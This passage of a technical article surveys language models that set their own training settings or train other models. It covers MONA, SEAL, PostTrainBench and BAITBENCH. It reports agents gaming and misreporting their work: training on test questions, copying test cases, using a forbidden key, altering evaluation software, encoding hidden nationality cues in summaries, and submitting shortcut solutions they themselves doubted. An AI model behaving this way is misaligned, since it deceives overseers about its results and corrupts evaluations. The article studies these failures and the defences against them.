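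This matches the behaviour of the ordinary policy-gradient agents in the 2020 game. After 70 training steps, Kimi was also 3.4 times as likely to favour causal decision theory, which judges an action only by what it causes. The experiment had no outer loop that selected whole policies, so it doesn't test whether population-based training would reverse the effect.

Giving the 2020 game to an already trained language model would test something different. *Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs*, which proposes this, notes that the test was designed for learning algorithms and that someone would have to decide how to tell the model its goal. A model might also cooperate because it imitates people in its training data who plan ahead, even if its training never rewarded it for later consequences.

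A discount factor of zero can also serve as a safety measure. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, train an agent on the reward for each step alone, so that an action gets no credit for making a later reward easier to obtain. To keep the agent useful over longer tasks, an overseer adds a reward for actions that seem likely to help later:

$$r_{\text{MONA}} = r_{\text{immediate}} + r_{\text{approval}}$$

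In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote a program and was rewarded if it passed them. The model was also rewarded for writing correct tests, regardless of how thoroughly they covered the problem. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write correct but trivial tests that its programs could easily pass. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did poorly on held-out tests. Training with MONA led to lower measured reward but better programs.

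The protection failed when approval depended on outcomes. In another task, a model summarised loan applications and was supposed to leave out the applicant's nationality, which predicted the correct decision in the artificial data. Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's judgement with the result of passing each summary to a frozen copy of the model, which decided on the loan. The model being trained learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries, and the frozen copy's decisions came to depend on it. Each update still used only the reward for the current step, but that reward now depended on what happened next.

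An outer loop could reintroduce the same information. If engineers trained a population with MONA but copied the models with the best final results, selection could favour early actions that made those results easier to achieve. Scoring each copy on fixed tasks that its earlier actions could not affect would remove that advantage. The population of eight language models described earlier met this condition for its puzzles, since no model could change the validation questions.

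## Language-model agents that choose their own training settings

The outer loops described so far have been formulas, search algorithms and small trained controllers, but a language model can also choose training settings. It reads a description of the task, writes a learning rate or a whole training program, and receives a score for the resulting model. If it can also run code and search the web, it has many ways to raise that score besides choosing good settings.

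### SEAL: a model that configures its own updates

Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, trained language models to write instructions for their own fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples. Their system, SEAL, has two nested loops. The model receives some material $C$, such as a few solved examples, and writes a self-edit $e$, which can contain training text, settings or both. The inner loop carries out the self-edit:

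$$\theta' = \text{fine-tune}(\theta,\, e)$$

The updated model is then tested, and the test result is the reward for the self-edit. The outer loop trains the original model to write self-edits that get more reward.

The reward depends on the parameters $\theta$ that the model had when it wrote the self-edit, because the same instructions can help one version of a model and harm another. For example, a learning rate of 1 reaches the minimum of the parabola with curvature 1 in one step, but doubles the error if the curvature rises to 3. The model's input includes $C$ but not the model's parameters, so it doesn't reflect such a change. Rewards from an earlier version can therefore be misleading, and Zweiger's team generated and scored every self-edit with the current version.

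Training was still unstable with GRPO and PPO. The team switched to a simpler method, ReST-EM, which throws away the self-edits that failed and trains the model to imitate the ones that worked. For $N$ tasks with $M$ self-edits each, the update follows

$$\frac{1}{NM} \sum_{i,j} r_{ij}\, \nabla \log p_\theta(e_{ij} \mid C_i)$$

where $r_{ij}$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. This is REINFORCE with rewards of 0 and 1, so a failure adds nothing to the sum. The formula also treats each reward as a fixed number, ignoring its dependence on $\theta$.

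The model chose its own learning rate in only one of the two main experiments. That experiment used ARC puzzles, in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of grids and applies it to a new grid. The model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, picked the learning rate, the number of passes through the data, which of four kinds of extra examples to generate, and which part of the text to compute the loss on. It wrote 15 sets of these choices, called self-edits, for each of 11 training puzzles. The team discarded any that needed more than 375 training steps and reinforced those that led to a correct answer.

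On eight other puzzles, 72.5% of the trained model's self-edits led to a correct answer, compared with 20% before reinforcement learning. Without fine-tuning, the model solved none of them. The 72.5% represents 29 successes in only 40 attempts, five per puzzle. The team had also selected puzzles that a good configuration could solve, and a hand-designed configuration from earlier work solved all of them.

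That hand-designed configuration used the same settings for every puzzle, including a learning rate of 0.0001 and two passes through the data. The trained model could therefore have improved by finding one good configuration and repeating it. The experiment doesn't show whether the model learned to match the learning rate to the puzzle, or how much of the gain came from the learning rate. Applying the model's most common self-edit to all eight puzzles would help settle the first question.

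### What SEAL's reward leaves out

In the other experiment, the model wrote training text and the team chose the learning rate by search. Qwen2.5-7B read a passage, wrote down implications of it, trained on them, and then answered questions without seeing the passage. Training on the passage alone gave 33.5% accuracy, and adding the model's own implications gave 39.7%. After two rounds of reinforcement learning, accuracy was 47.0%, slightly above the 46.3% achieved with implications from GPT-4.1, a much larger model.

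When Zweiger and colleagues applied updates for several passages in a row, accuracy on the earlier passages gradually fell. The reward covered only the latest passage, so it did not reflect this loss. The model did not choose its own learning rate here, so that choice can't have caused the forgetting. But the same kind of reward would be risky for a model that did choose, because a high rate that fixed the new passage in memory and erased older knowledge would still receive full reward. The team suggests penalising drops in performance on earlier tasks.

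The method also takes a lot of computation, since every reward requires fine-tuning and testing a model. Each trial in the passage experiment took 30 to 45 seconds, and one round of 750 trials took about six hours on two processors.

Another limit is that every passage needs questions with known answers. The team proposes that the model could write these questions itself, which would let SEAL learn from ordinary text. In the current experiments, the model has no control over the test, so it has few ways to earn reward except by making an update that helps. A model that wrote its own questions could earn reward by writing easy ones, much as the model in the MONA experiment wrote trivial tests for its own programs.

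### Ten hours to train another model

Agents that train other models usually have far more freedom. In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave each agent a base model, which had been trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. The agent had ten hours on one H100 processor to raise the model's score on a given benchmark. It could search the web, but it received no starter code, training data or settings. The study used four base models and seven benchmarks, giving 28 combinations.

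| Models tested | Weighted average score |
|---|---|
| Base models | 7.5% |
| Base models shown a few solved examples | 18.1% |
| Base models trained by the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2% |
| Official instruction-trained versions | 51.1% |

The average gives more weight to benchmarks on which the official versions gained less. A point on graduate-level science questions counts about three times as much as a point on function calling, where the model must write a correct command for another program.

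Much of the agents' progress probably came from teaching the models to answer in the right format, since a few solved examples raise the score to 18.1% without any training. Function calling is an exception, because examples hardly helped there, but training by Opus 4.6 raised the score from 1.5% to 75.9%. On this benchmark, agents sometimes beat the official versions of the models, as with Gemma-3-4B (89% against 67%) and SmolLM3-3B (91% against 84%). The official models have to do many other things, so these comparisons favour the agents.

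Scores for Claude models had risen quickly, from 9.9% for Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, to 17.1% for Opus 4.5, released that November, and 23.2% for Opus 4.6. Several generations of models have appeared since the benchmark came out in March 2026, so 23.2% is probably well below what agents can now do.

These agents are slow as outer loops. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 started training a model on 203,178 examples, but training timed out after nearly six hours, with 38% of the work done. The agent then cut the data to 20,000 examples and finished in time to test the result and train once more. It raised the coding score from 0% to 37.3%, but the failed first attempt had taken more than half of its ten hours. Opus 4.6 typically wrote between three and eight versions of its training script per task, and GPT-5.3 Codex wrote one or two. With so few measurements, an agent has to rely mostly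 on what it already knows about good settings.

All the agents relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers. Only Claude models added reinforcement learning, always as a second stage. Between versions, the agents mostly changed the data, the formatting and the training settings. Rank and colleagues did not test the learning rate separately, so the scores can't show how well the agents chose it.

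### Cheating on PostTrainBench

The rules forbade training on test data, changing the evaluation code, or fine-tuning any model other than the one provided. Another language model inspected each run's code and data, and any run it flagged received only the base model's score. An audit of newly tested agents produced 23 flags for contamination with test data across five agents.

| What the agent did | Example |
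|---|---|
| Trained directly on the test questions | MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 science questions and repeated them ten times |
| Copied test questions into its own scripts | Claude Opus 4.6 renamed the functions but kept their logic and test cases |
| Used details of the evaluation to write training data | Kimi K2.5 extracted themes and grading criteria from the health benchmark's files |
| Trained on a data set that contained versions of the test questions | Opus 4.6 used a public coding collection with problems derived from the test |

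In a separate case, Kimi K2.5 failed several times to train a model, then submitted the official version instead and openly disclosed this in its script. In earlier trials with simpler instructions, one agent changed the evaluation software to inflate its scores.

Some violations look more like mistakes. The function-calling benchmark has a section labelled "train" that contains the test questions, and GPT-5.1 Codex Max repeatedly used it. The same agent had an OpenAI key that it was supposed to use only for evaluation. After about two and a half hours, it noted that it must not use the key to generate training data. At around seven hours, after many failed attempts, it did. Rank's team thinks the rule had probably dropped out of the agent's context window.

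Opus 4.6 had the highest score and the most flags for suspected cheating, 12 in 84 runs, and the team argues that more capable agents are better at finding exploits. The evidence for a general trend is weak, because Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-highest score, 21.6%, and no flags, while Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5 both had flags with scores of about 10%. The language model that checked the runs can also miss cheating or flag honest work.

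### Autoresearch and gains that may not be real

In Autoresearch, an open-source project that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in 2026, an agent tries to improve the training of a small language model that starts from random parameters. The agent changes the training code, runs an experiment, and keeps the change if the score improves. Its instructions are to log every experiment, including failures, and to track each change with git, a version control system.

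In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) ran autoresearch with five agents and saw no cheating. They then pressured the agents, for instance by setting impossible targets or saying the results were for a funding demonstration, and still saw no clear cheating. They add that reports of cheating in autoresearch are far more limited than for PostTrainBench, although autoresearch has many more users.

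A loop of this kind can record false gains without any cheating, because the best of many noisy scores is usually a lucky one. Suppose an agent measures a baseline and then tries 100 changes, none of which has any real effect. If the agent keeps every change that sets a new best score, it will record about four improvements on average.

Prasad and colleagues attribute the lack of cheating in autoresearch to its clear instructions and scientific routine. They found some support for this in PostTrainBench. When they removed the rules against specific kinds of cheating, Claude cheated in four of five runs, sometimes by training on the test set. They then added one line that asked the agent to log its experiments. Claude cheated in two of three runs without this line and in none of three runs with it. But even if the line had no effect, two cheating runs out of six would both fall in the group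 without it one time in five by chance.

### BAITBENCH: planted shortcuts

BAITBENCH, a larger experiment that the same team published in August 2026, casts doubt on the logging explanation. Its instructions closely follow those of autoresearch, including the log and the use of git, but its data contain shortcuts. The agent receives training data and a public test set, and edits a prediction program to try to get the best score on the public test. A fixed, read-only program computes that score. The team then scores the final submission on a held-out test that lacks the shortcut and that the agent never sees.

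All three tasks give the agent 50 numbers, or features, for each row of a table. In the first task, the rows come from sources such as users or devices, and each source has five rows, four in the training data and one in the public test. The value to predict is

$$y = \beta \cdot x + b_s + \text{noise}$$

where $x$ contains the features, $\beta$ is a fixed list of weights, and $b_s$ is an offset for source $s$ that the features don't reveal. About 40% of the variance in $y$ comes from the features, 40% from the offset and 20% from noise. If $y$ has a standard deviation of 1, the best honest predictor has a typical error of $\sqrt{0.4 + 0.2} \approx 0.77$. Averaging the four training values from the same source captures the offset as well and cuts the error to about $\sqrt{0.2 + 0.05} = 0.5$. On the held-out test every source is new, so there is nothing to average.

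In the second task, each public test row has four near-copies in the training data with exactly the same value of $y$, and the data has no source labels. An agent that finds the closest training row and copies its value can reach an error of zero. A predictor that does not use the near-copies has an error of about 0.8 because part of $y$ is random. The held-out rows have no near-copies.

In the third task, the features are random and the answers are coin flips, so no legitimate method has an expected accuracy above 50%. An agent can still raise its public score by trying many methods and keeping the one that happens to score highest. The best of 20 random attempts would score about 71% on the smallest version, which has 20 public test rows, but only about 50.7% on the largest, which has 20,000.

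Seven agents each attempted 180 runs. In half of the runs, the agent had an extra rule not to rely on leaked data, duplicates, overlapping sources or other shortcuts, and to reject any experiment that seemed to have improved the score in this way. The table gives the share of runs that language-model judges classed as gaming the signal.

| Agent | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.9% | 73.3% |
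| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.9% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.8% | 62.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.1% | 58.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.2% | 37.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.1% | 59.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.5% | 21.1% |
| All agents | 60.2% | 54.0% |

The gaming rate across both conditions was 57.1%. It was 82.5% in the task with shared sources, 72.5% in the one with near-copies, and only 16.3% in the coin-flip task. Kimi's rate was low partly because more than half of its runs logged no experiments. Among its other runs, the rate was 46.8%.

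Some of the runs without the extra rule may reflect an unstated goal more than a willingness to cheat. In those runs, the agents were told to get the lowest error on the public test, but not that the program had to work for new sources. Averaging earlier values from the same user is a good method if the program will serve the same users later, and copying the value of the closest known case is a standard technique. The 54.0% is stronger evidence of a willingness to cheat, because the extra rule explicitly covered overlapping sources and duplicates.

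The rule lowered the overall rate of gaming by 6.2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3 to 9.5. GPT-5.4 accounted for much of the drop. The rise for DeepSeek could be due to chance. The runs were also compared in 552 pairs with the same agent and data, one run with the rule and one without. Both runs gamed the signal in 282 pairs, only the run without the rule did in 55, and only the run with it did in 27.

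The rule also changed how the agents described their work. Among pairs that gamed the signal both times, the share of runs in which the agent questioned its method's validity rose from 9.7% to 26.5%, but these agents still submitted the solution. Asking agents to write a judgement of each experiment's validity didn't reduce gaming. Among runs that logged at least one experiment, the gaming rate was 55.6% without this request and 56.3% with it.

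### How Prasad's team checked the judges

Two language models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, judged every run. They saw the agent's actions, its final program and log, and its scores on both the public and the held-out tests. They agreed on 93.6% of the 1,258 runs. Since each judge classed a little over half of the runs as gaming, they would have agreed about 50% of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

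$$\kappa = \frac{0.936 - 0.5}{1 - 0.5} \approx 0.87$$

A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. In the coin-flip task kappa was only 0.52, because the judges used different criteria to distinguish luck from overfitting. Leaving that task out would raise the overall rate of gaming to 77.5%, so the disagreement doesn't explain why the rate is high.

Both judges were also among the agents tested, so their ratings might have favored models from their own company. The team found no significant sign of this. GLM-5.2, a third judge from an unrelated model family, classified 59.5% of runs as gaming, close to the original 57.1%.

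Agreement among language models does not prove that they are right, and the comparison with people is weaker. The team collected 31 human judgements, mostly of difficult cases. In the 25 where the person and both model judges gave a clear answer, each model matched the person 19 times. That is a poor result for hard cases and is little evidence of how accurate the models are on typical ones.

The held-out scores make the typical cases easier to believe. In the two prediction tasks, the median gap between held-out and public error was about 1.0 for runs classed as gaming and 0.01 for the others. In the coin-flip task, the median drop in accuracy was 25 points for runs classed as gaming and 0.5 points for the others. The judges had seen these scores when they classified the runs, so the gaps do not independently confirm the classifications. Still, a gap of that size means the reported gain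 disappeared on new data, whether or not the behaviour counts as gaming.

### How little of this involved the learning rate

Almost all of this gaming worked through the data or the evaluation. PostTrainBench's agents could choose any learning rate, but they broke the rules by using test questions, submitting the wrong model or using a forbidden key. BAITBENCH's most popular shortcuts work with methods that have no learning rate, such as taking an average. Limiting the learning rate would not have prevented any of these.

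Training settings can help a model memorise test questions that have leaked into its training data. MiniMax M2.5 repeated the test questions ten times, which has much the same effect as ten passes through them, and a higher learning rate would also speed up memorisation. Capping these settings low enough to prevent memorisation would hold back legitimate learning too, so keeping the test questions out of the training data is a more direct solution.

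An agent could game the signal through the learning rate by trying many values on the same public test and keeping the one that happened to score best. BAITBENCH's coin-flip task is the closest to this, because the agent can gain there by repeated trial and error. Both judges found gaming in 41 runs of that task, and in every one the evidence was in the agent's history, not its final program. Someone who reviewed only the finished training script would likewise see an ordinary learning rate and couldn't tell how many others the agent had tried. A complete log would show this, provided the agent couldn't leave experiments out.

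### What instructions, locked evaluators and hidden tests achieve

Instructions reduce cheating by some agents in some settings. Removing PostTrainBench's rules led to frequent cheating in the small test by Prasad's team, and BAITBENCH's extra rule lowered GPT-5.4's gaming rate by 24 points. But Opus 4.6 broke PostTrainBench's rules in about one run in seven, and its gaming rate on BAITBENCH stayed above 70% even with a rule that described the shortcuts. Agents in BAITBENCH also often broke the instructions by reading the public test answers and using them to compare methods. The judges did not count this as gaming if the submitted program was clean, so the 57.1% figure excludes some rule violations.

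It is safer to enforce important rules with permissions. In PostTrainBench, a separate service could have held the evaluation key and returned only scores, so the agent could not have used the key to generate data. Results from the Reward Hacking Benchmark support this approach, since hiding unneeded files and protecting the grading code removed most exploits. Blocking downloads of known test sets and unapproved models would also help, but agents need some outside data to do the job, and a data set that seems legitimate can contain test questions, as the coding collection used by Opus 4.6 did.

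A read-only evaluator prevents one serious kind of cheating, in which agents manipulate the evaluator itself. Prasad and colleagues cite a benchmark by Yonas Atinafu and Robin Cohen in which agents did this in about half of ordinary runs. BAITBENCH's evaluator was read-only, but agents still gamed the signal in more than half of the runs. The evaluator calculated every score correctly, but the data allowed a method that would fail elsewhere to score well.

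A hidden test can reveal such a failure, but only if it removes the shortcut. If Prasad's team had held out a random fifth of the rows from the first task, most of the sources would also have appeared in the training data, and averaging would have scored about as well as before. The team instead drew entirely new sources for the test. To build such a test, designers have to think about how the conditions of use will differ from the training data. They may not know which difference matters on a real task, because nobody has planted the shortcut.

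A different weakness of PostTrainBench's final scores is that agents could copy the test questions from the web. The agents could also run the scoring script on the benchmark as often as time allowed, which makes the scores less reliable even when nobody copies the questions. New questions that the designers kept private until the end would address both problems.

Hidden tests detect gaming after it has happened, so they protect the result only if engineers act on a bad score. They can reject the submission, as PostTrainBench does with flagged runs. If they instead send the hidden score back to the agent for another attempt, or run many agents and keep the one that scores best, the hidden test becomes part of the outer loop and is no longer held out.
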